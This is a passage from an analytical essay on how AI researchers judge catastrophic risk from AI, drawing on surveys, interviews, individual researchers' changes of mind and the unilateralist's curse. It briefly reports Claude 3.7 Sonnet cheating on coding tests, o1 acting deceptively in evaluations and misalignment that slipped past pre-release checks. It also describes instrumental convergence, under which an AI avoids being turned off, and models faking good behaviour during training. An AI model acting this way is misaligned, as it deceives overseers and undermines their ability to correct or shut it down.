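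### People who don't reply

Both surveys rely on answers from a small minority of the people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4 per cent of those invited. For AI Impacts' latest survey, the equivalent share is about 8 per cent. If the people who reply think differently from those who don't, the results will be skewed even when the number of answers is large.

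An extreme example comes from Harvard, where Kestin and Soares put AI Impacts' general question in March 2026 to people who had come to hear a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50 per cent, ten times the median for AI researchers in 2023, to about 70 per cent. Self-selection is one possible explanation for the high estimates. Others are that most of the audience worked outside academia or had retired, and that Kestin and Soares had told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

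AI Impacts tries to keep its surveys from attracting only researchers who are worried about AI. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents 50 dollars, and about 95 per cent of those who started answering finished the survey, so few people quit at the questions about extinction.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate in 2023 was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. This is the best evidence that a large turnout of committed worriers did not produce that median. AI Impacts has not published the same comparison for the 2024 answers in its *FAQ*, so the 2023 comparison is weaker support for the newer median of 10 per cent.

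This check also can't detect sceptics who don't take part. Thomas Dietterich refused to answer one such survey because he disliked its questions. If many people who share his view did the same, the results would make researchers look more worried than they are. In 2024, people who declined an AI Impacts survey could follow a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down.

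Other gaps in the sample could make researchers look less worried than they are. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to reply as the average, and those who did reply gave higher estimates of the risk. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply, and they expected both very good and very bad outcomes less often. Staff at frontier laboratories are probably under-represented as well, because their companies publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey, but it isn't obvious how that affects the result.

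Researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more made up 51 per cent of those who answered. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would be only 34 per cent of the field. If they were half as likely to reply, they would be 68 per cent. In either case, a large number of researchers would take the risk seriously, but in the first case they would be fewer than half of the field.

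### A panel of risk specialists

People who study AI risk for a living give more alarming answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts rate a set of questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their ratings. The panel rated 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, over three rounds.

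For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The average was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, which include deception, weapons design and self-replication. The average for competition between developers was 16.6 per cent, so these experts see the race as one of the main dangers. With practical safeguards, the average stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24.

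The threshold for "catastrophe" was much lower here than in the surveys of researchers. A million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Humanity could recover from any of these. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could push some risks above or below 10 per cent. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities together would count some harms more than once.

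The panel's members were also different. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they came from 37 countries and included policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. People in these jobs may know more about how AI could cause harm than someone who designs neural networks, but people who think the risks are small are less likely to choose such jobs. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many people who build AI share its conclusions.

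### Support for the reasons to proceed

Surveys seldom cover why researchers carry on, but some include questions related to the reasons in earlier sections. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 per cent of researchers think the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent think the risks are greater, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in 2023. Many researchers therefore share Clune's first reason, that the benefits are worth it, although the question did not mention extinction and many respondents presumably had more ordinary risks in mind.

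Opinion is more divided on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked, without defining AGI, 51 per cent agreed that it is, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent). Clune, for example, believes both that the technology is coming and that it is dangerous. The survey did not ask whether respondents thought their own work made no difference, which is a stronger claim than that somebody will build AGI.

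Nearly a quarter of the answers about the greatest worry concerned what users do with AI, such as using it maliciously or relying on it too much. Many researchers apparently worry about users without thinking that users' behavior excuses developers, since two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

Interviews can go further because the interviewer can present an argument and hear the reply. In early 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and later analysed the coded transcripts with Maheen Shermohammed. Many of the researchers said at some point in the interview that people would eventually build something like general AI. Others thought this would never happen,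 often because they could not see how current progress would lead to it.

The researchers split over whether such systems would be hard to align. Those who disagreed that it would be hard commonly said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch faults before release, or that nobody would give a system such badly designed goals. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems with one another too. Others were more concerned about misuse or other large-scale risks.

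Most of these objections concern q, the chance in the formula that safeguards are not ready. In 2022, researchers were often relying on ordinary engineering to provide those safeguards. Anthropic has admitted that its checks before release missed severe misalignment, which is evidence against relying on testing alone, but the interviews are now too old to show how many researchers would still rely on testing alone.

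### Self-improving AI and one's own research

A small poll by the publication Cybernews comes closest to asking about recursive self-improvement. From 1 to 9 October 2026, Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A further 33.3 per cent thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 per cent ruled it out.

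Among respondents, 26.2 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. They were probably using the term in its wider sense. If so, many researchers no longer consider the danger far off. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful models and 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. That is well above the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' survey, although the questions differed.

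The poll came a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, when people with strong views may have been especially keen to answer. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 30.4 per cent figure. Cybernews also asked about the technology in general, so the results don't show whether respondents who think self-improving AI is very dangerous work on it themselves or on something harmless.

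In a study published in 2023, Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers from several branches of computer science about whether and how they considered the unintended consequences of their own research. The researchers generally thought this was important but rarely did it. They had no established procedure for it, and academia rewarded them for making progress and publishing quickly.

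The interviews included only twenty people and covered computer science in general, not self-improving AI, so they cannot show how common this is. Clune has thought about the danger for years and can list his reasons for going ahead, but the interviews suggest that other researchers may go ahead because they have never weighed the risks of their own method. A survey of beliefs would miss this explanation, because researchers asked for a reason would give one they had thought of while filling it in.

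## How workplace, knowledge and experience shape these views

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could endanger humanity. LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1 per cent, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* All three understand the technical arguments, so expertise alone doesn't explain their disagreement.

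Severin Field has studied such disagreements with a survey of AI experts and then a set of interviews. His results show fairly well how opinion differs between groups of researchers, but most explanations for the differences are still conjecture.

### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that contribute to AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven were found through a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, and ten through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had left one, and nine were at universities. The other five worked elsewhere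 in industry or for nonprofits.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field read the transcripts and labelled recurring ideas, a method social scientists call coding. For a few questions, including how serious a risk each participant saw, the team gave Claude one transcript at a time and had it choose a category.

Twenty of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would make other dangers worse by speeding everything up. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that people and institutions would adapt too slowly. Neither concern requires an intelligence explosion, and 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 11 participants must therefore have called automated research a top risk while doubting that it would lead to explosive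 growth.

Participants mentioned computing power in 11 interviews, more often than any other limit. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

It is safer to treat these counts as approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Field and colleagues write that all but one participant acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement. They also report in the abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, but in the results they give the figure as half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

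The sample was not random either. Field and colleagues looked for people who had thought about the subject and deliberately included contrarians, so 20 out of 25 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of AI researchers agree. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, funded the study and supplied some of the contacts. Krueger is the critic who called the research at the Rio workshop unconscionable. Field developed the codes alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have labelled the transcripts the same way. Claude may also have made mistakes, and its developer, Anthropic, had staff among the participants. These limitations affect the counts more than the reasons participants gave, which are the more useful part of the study.

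### Laboratories and universities

The clearest divide was between laboratories and universities. Most researchers at frontier laboratories saw a fairly clear path from today's systems to automated AI research, while academics more often thought this automation would require a conceptual breakthrough. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a laboratory researcher who expected gradual change. Former laboratory staff had mixed views.

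Some participants thought selection explained the divide. People who believe in the technology leave universities for companies that offer enormous salaries and research budgets, according to Field (2026) in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. If selection is the whole explanation, agreement inside a laboratory is weak evidence about AI, because the staff would have agreed before they arrived. People at the laboratories suggested this explanation themselves, which counts in its favour because it makes their own consensus less impressive.

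Others pointed to how closely insiders had watched the field progress. A former laboratory researcher said that insiders remember what models could do two and four years ago and which objections turned out to be wrong. This would be a good reason to give their forecasts extra weight, though people who see the same surprise can still interpret it differently. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that computers would need at least 20 more years of basic research to describe an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions. Poggio replied that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw.

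Sceptical participants attributed predictions of rapid progress to commercial hype, saying that companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. But Field and colleagues promised anonymity, which removes most of the reason to give a sales pitch, and laboratory researchers still expected rapid progress. These researchers may have come to believe a pitch that they hear every day at work.

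Academic culture could have the opposite effect. One professor said that academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. A PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a laboratory researcher thought that academics feared for their funding. Participants said that leaders at the laboratories encouraged such discussions. This difference may lead academics to keep quiet about their worries and make it easy for laboratory staff to voice ones they have barely examined. Academics also have good reason to be sceptical after decades of broken promises about AI.

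Distance from Silicon Valley could shape researchers' views as much as the type of employer does. A professor from China told Field that people there generally think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly want useful products. Participants with German and British perspectives described similar scepticism. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative.

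People who have worked at AI companies have technical doubts too. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each member of staff, providing 900 times as much mental work. The five guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. They saw a large bottleneck even though the interviewers, who found them through their own networks, thought they represented people who expect fairly quick progress.

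What participants say about one another cannot show which explanation is right. A study that followed researchers for several years, or compared their public and private statements, could tell some of them apart:

| Explanation | What such a study should find |
|---|---|
| Selection | Future laboratory staff already expect rapid progress before they are hired |
| Closeness to progress | Their forecasts change after they join, and prove more accurate than outsiders' |
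| Commercial hype | They make bolder predictions in public than in private |
| Fear of ridicule | Academics take the danger more seriously in private than in public |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. How closely researchers work with the best models will also matter more if companies keep those models to themselves, because academics and laboratory staff will then share less evidence.

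### Two kinds of caution

Researchers can also disagree about what to do with the same evidence. One laboratory researcher told Field about METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a person. If the recent trend is real, the researcher said, "you can put it on a calendar". A respondent to Field's earlier survey, who had just read a passage that extrapolated from trends, objected that nobody with a scientific brain would do so. The respondent wrote that investing in the stock market would have made them very rich if trends could predict the future.

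In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio finds a similar disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

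In a laboratory, Fermi's kind of caution keeps scientists from announcing discoveries that aren't real, but it is a much riskier rule for deciding whether to prepare for a disaster. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told The New Yorker that he could be wrong about how far off human-level AI was, but added, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." Someone trained to think this way may put the danger at 10 per cent in a survey and then carry on as if it were zero. This could help explain why so many researchers report a high risk and so few seem to act on it, but neither of Field's studies tested the idea.

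### Knowing the vocabulary

Field ran a survey to test whether researchers who worry less also know less about AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

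About 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a mild statement that many sceptics could also accept. In the same survey, 43 per cent said that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Respondents also rated their familiarity with eight terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system that manages trains and one that designs drugs would both fail if someone turned them off, so each would have a reason to avoid being turned off, even if nobody had given it that goal. More money and computing power would also help both.

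Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Yet 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some respondents evidently accepted the idea without knowing its name, so whether they knew the term is a poor measure of how much they had thought about the problem.

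The respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with the terms. Field reports a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks. He calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but this correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 26 people knew the term that well, so the 15 per cent is about four people.

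Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample could also produce much of the gap by themselves, since they know the terms because of their jobs and hardly any of them think that turning AI off will always work. Here is an example with invented numbers for 110 people:

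| Group | People | Think people can always turn AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, who all know the term | 10 | 0 |
| Others who know the term | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Others who don't know it | 85 | 34 (40%) |

Outside the safety group, knowing the term makes no difference. But among everyone who knows it, 6 out of 25 people (24 per cent) think they can always turn AI off. The gap between 24 and 40 per cent is more than half as large as the gap Field found.

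In one part of the survey, Field tested whether a short reading would change respondents' level of concern. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings: a summary of alignment worries by Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies, a dramatic account of AI's near future, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. He compared their answers before and after the reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the effect of the readings that warned of danger was not clearly different from that of the news article.

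This counts against the idea that a short explanation will persuade sceptics. It is weak evidence about longer study, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 for each reading. A critic of the safety field could also reverse Field's argument. Safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so they may worry because they are unfamiliar with how the systems work. The survey supports that conclusion no better than it supports Field's.

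### Geoffrey Hinton

In 2015 Hinton was working at Google and did not expect human-level AI before 2070. At a meeting of the Royal Society in London, he told Nick Bostrom that political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said, according to The New Yorker, that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who had said of the atomic bomb that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it.

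Hinton left Google in 2023. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did, as Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* also reported. He had come to think the new systems might be better than the brain at some tasks, and he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer.

He had mostly changed his mind about timing. In 2015 he already expected governments to misuse AI, and he told The New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. His forecast put these dangers far off, but the reason he gave for continuing was curiosity, which is not among the usual arguments. A survey might easily have recorded one of those arguments instead. One remark at a conference can't show how many of his colleagues felt the same, but it suggests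 that researchers' published reasons may not be the ones that motivate them.

In the same 2023 interview, Hinton said that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. By calling the argument an excuse, he showed how little he trusted it. It is also less convincing for him than for most researchers, because few others believed in neural networks when he began working on them in 1972. Someone else might well have done the work, but perhaps many years later.

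Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. Laboratory employees who sound calm in public may be considering how their statements would affect their own employers.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio has described his change of mind in more detail. He read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* around 2019 and understood the argument that a superhuman AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. But he thought AI research was on a good course and human-level AI was decades to centuries away. His own systems were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason.

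When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. He had spent over two years on a method that might supply the reasoning it still lacked, so he could see how the gap might close. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and signed the letter calling for a pause.

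Bengio writes that he had been "somehow looking the other way". He explains that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they find comfort in reassuring arguments when someone suggests that the work could be very destructive. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. A BBC headline claimed that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies telling the BBC that.

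Bengio's case is relevant to Field's survey because he had known the central arguments for about four years without changing course, which is hard to explain if researchers stay calm because they are unfamiliar with those arguments. Reading Russell may still have prepared him to recognize the significance of ChatGPT. His experience also casts some doubt on the idea that people have to work at a frontier laboratory to feel close to progress, because he was at a university and the model that changed his mind was available to everyone.

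Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are impressive because both had spent decades on the technology and neither had an obvious reason to want bad news about it. But they were responding to many of the same models, so they did not change their minds independently. Marcus may also have been responding to those models when he signed the same letter as Bengio. LeCun saw them too and was not persuaded. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir, shows how differently people can react to the same work. The researcher who wrote it was drawn to neural networks by Hinton's online course and by an early program that generated text one character at a time, and has spent 12 years arguing about AI risk.

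### People who became less worried

Well-known examples of researchers who became less worried are harder to find, partly because such changes attract little news coverage. The closest is Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". When he first explained his optimism in 2022, it was unclear whether language models would remain controllable as companies relied more on reinforcement learning, which might have produced agents that deceived people in pursuit of their own goals. The early results were not reassuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1 often behaved deceptively in evaluations.

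Leike started out fairly optimistic, so his views have changed much less than Hinton's or Bengio's. He also works for a company that benefits if people think alignment is achievable, and he wrote before Anthropic admitted that its checks had missed severe misalignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his own caution that a problem can be solvable without having been solved.

An online commenter described a sharper reversal, from worry about existential risk from AI to general scepticism about it. The commenter once thought that a model would probably learn to fake good behaviour during training. They now think that good behaviour is quite simple to learn, so a model is unlikely to learn to fake it instead. This argument is more useful than the fact that it convinced one person, because other people can examine it.

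### Who gains from which belief

Critics on both sides accuse each other of motivated reasoning, which means believing something because it is convenient. Bengio describes doing this himself, which is good evidence that it happens. But the laboratory staff Field interviewed took automated research more seriously than the academics did, which suggests that salaries and pride don't simply make builders dismiss the danger.

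It is more accurate to say that an employee with shares in an AI company gains from believing that the technology will be extremely powerful and that the company can control it (a high p and a low q in the formula from the first section). Field treats these as separate questions because the people he interviewed disagreed about both whether AI could improve itself past human level and whether that would turn out well. Someone can therefore be alarmed about the technology's power but complacent about its safety. Insiders who stay to make AI safer have a further motive to believe that their presence helps.

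Academics and safety researchers also have interests that could bias them. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, so a professor may prefer to think that progress depends on new ideas. For safety researchers, grants, jobs and reputations depend on the danger being real. Field did his survey while on a safety fellowship and interpreted a weak correlation as a sign that sceptics lacked knowledge. We would expect this if he were biased, but it doesn't prove that he was, because scientists in every discipline oversell weak correlations. Companies can also benefit from alarm, because it makes their products sound powerful.

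In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry. He had reason to want this, because taking the danger seriously meant doubting the value of his own career. His warning is therefore somewhat more credible than it would be if he had nothing to lose. People can still be wrong when they argue against their own interests, and Bengio accepts that he probably has biases too.

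As with the threshold test for values, asking people in advance what would change their minds is more useful than examining their motives, which can't show whether their claims are true. Field asked this, and 22 of the 25 transcripts contain an answer. One researcher at a large technology company said they would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. If that happens, a second interview could show whether the researcher changes their mind or finds a new objection.

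## What follows when researchers disagree and decide alone

AI Impacts' surveys show that AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. If each of them decides alone whether to pursue a dangerous method, the ones who worry least will go ahead, whatever the average opinion is. The more widely opinions vary, the more likely somebody is to approve of a method that most colleagues would reject.

### The unilateralist's curse

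When any one of several people who want to do good can take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it is likely to be someone who overestimates its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where bidders estimate what an item is worth and the highest bidder, who wins, has often paid too much.

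Suppose that the true value of pursuing a method is −1, so nobody should pursue it. Each researcher's estimate is −1 plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each researcher goes ahead if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than 1. A single researcher holds back with probability 0.841, and all N of them hold back with probability 0.841^N, so

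chance that at least one proceeds = 1 − 0.841^N

This is 16 per cent for one researcher, 58 per cent for five, 82 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 25.

Each researcher in the example wants what is best for everyone, has no bias towards going ahead and makes the right decision 84 per cent of the time. The group still goes wrong because the others can't stop a researcher who mistakenly decides to go ahead.

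The result depends on the spread of opinion as well as the average. With ten researchers and a true value of −1, the chance that someone proceeds is 82 per cent. Halving the standard deviation lowers that chance to 21 per cent, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to more than 97 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible real case. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

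The curse also helps explain why dangerous research can seem inevitable. If one of the 25 researchers in the example decides never to pursue the method, the chance that somebody else will is still 98 per cent. She would be right to think that her restraint makes almost no difference, even though all 25 could prevent the harm by following a common rule.

### How well the example fits AI research

AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so their errors are not independent. If half of the variance in each researcher's error comes from a mistake they all share, the curse is weaker but still substantial. The chance that at least one proceeds falls from 58 to 41 per cent for five researchers, from 82 to 54 per cent for ten and from 99 to 69 per cent for 25.

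The number of people who can use a method varies greatly. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. If only three could afford a particular method and each decided once, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 40 per cent. Publication increases the number of people who can use a method, because everyone who can repeat the work then has a decision to make. For example, anyone can download the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine and run it with a newer language model.

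One person can also publish against the wishes of everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one mentions it at a conference and the details soon become widely known.

The example assumes that one person's decision is enough to do all the harm, which fits revealing a secret better than it fits a long research programme. If self-improving AI becomes dangerous only after hundreds of people have worked on it for years, the number of people who proceed matters more than whether anyone does. On average, only four of the 25 researchers in the example would go ahead, and they might be too few to get that far.

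The model also assumes that everyone is trying to estimate the same value. A researcher who would welcome machines as humanity's successors may agree with colleagues about every fact and still go ahead, so comparing estimates would not change the decision. Salaries and ambition can also lead people to proceed when they know the work is bad for everyone else. The curse adds to these problems and would remain even if the field contained only altruists.

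### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They could do this by sharing their evidence, correcting their own estimates or following a group decision they disagree with. The table applies several such rules to five researchers with independent errors. The useful method has a true value of +1.

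| Rule | Harmful method goes ahead | Useful method fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may proceed | 58% | under 0.1% |
| Anyone may block | under 0.1% | 58% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| The average estimate decides | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone may proceed if their own estimate is above 1 | 11% | 3% |

If everyone has a veto, the group makes the opposite error. It blocks a useful method 58 per cent of the time, because at least one of the five wrongly thinks the method is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be errors of this kind.

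Researchers can follow the last rule without talking to one another. Each asks how much they would trust their own estimate if everybody else had decided against the method, since that is when their own decision matters. In one version of the model, the best threshold for going ahead is an estimated value of 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. Real projects don't have values on such a scale, but a researcher can still demand a larger margin of benefit when many others could do the same work. Colleagues can also look more supportive than they are, because people who go ahead with a project write papers about it, while people who decide against one usually publish nothing.

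Majority votes and averages do best in the table, but they are less reliable when people make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in the errors is shared, a group that averages its estimates approves the harmful method about 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The result also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to do something leaves out those who never acquired the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among people who build self-improving AI would exclude researchers who chose not to build it for that reason, as well as everyone else who might be harmed.

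Biologists have deferred to a group decision at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. This shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, though they stopped for less than a year and had a plan for deciding what to do next.

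Deference also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle, and an online critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission against them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most people with the same access would presumably have kept them secret. Jacob Coxon might likewise have said nothing about Anthropic if he had deferred to his colleagues there. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons.

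Their principle is easier to defend for actions that nobody can undo. Coxon's former employer can answer a warning it considers mistaken, but a laboratory can't take back a dangerous method once others have copied it. Researchers might also defer to the wrong people. In a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas noted that conformity could help already powerful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, stick together. If the heads of a few AI companies agreed that their work was safe, an employee who deferred to them would help them continue it.

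### Ethics review at conferences

Conferences are a natural place for a group to judge research, and NeurIPS has tried this since 2020. Reviewers rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020). The next year, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. The organisers rejected one paper and set ethical conditions for eight others, all of which they eventually accepted. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) say they wanted to educate authors, not police them.

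The ethics flags were inconsistent. NeurIPS had two separate committees review 882 of the papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.6, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but still on few papers. Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees split on whether to accept 203 of the papers.

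Inconsistent decisions among conferences matter because researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. If each conference has a 20 per cent chance of accepting a paper that it should refuse on ethical grounds, and the conferences decide independently, the paper has a 67 per cent chance of being accepted within five attempts. The unilateralist's curse then applies to conferences instead of individual researchers.

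In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 ICLR submissions with ethics flags. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 of those to later public versions. They then checked whether the authors had changed what the reviewer had objected to in each later version.

| Change after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 |
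| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17 per cent had changed the research itself. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

These figures could make ethics review look less effective than it is. Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some of the flags were probably mistaken, in which case the authors had no reason to change their methods. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that at least 103 of the 419 flagged papers in that year's main track had no apparent ethical problem. ACL Rolling Review, another review system, warns in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging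 Guidelines* that too many flags might hold up valuable research.

A flag at NeurIPS currently can't block a paper by itself. NeurIPS (2026) says that ethics reviewers only advise the programme committee, which may reject a paper in rare cases of gross violation. This avoids giving every worried reviewer a veto, but it also makes the remedy weak. Even a rejection doesn't keep a method secret, since ICLR, for example, lets authors post papers online before review.

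Ethics review also concentrates on harms other than loss of control over AI. In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 122 main-track papers for discrimination, bias or fairness concerns, 91 for privacy and security, and 76 for harmful applications or impact. Loss of control was not among the listed categories. The current NeurIPS code of ethics does ask authors to consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, and it bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. But a paper on self-improving AI could satisfy the rules on consent, privacy and bias and still help someone else build a dangerous system years later.

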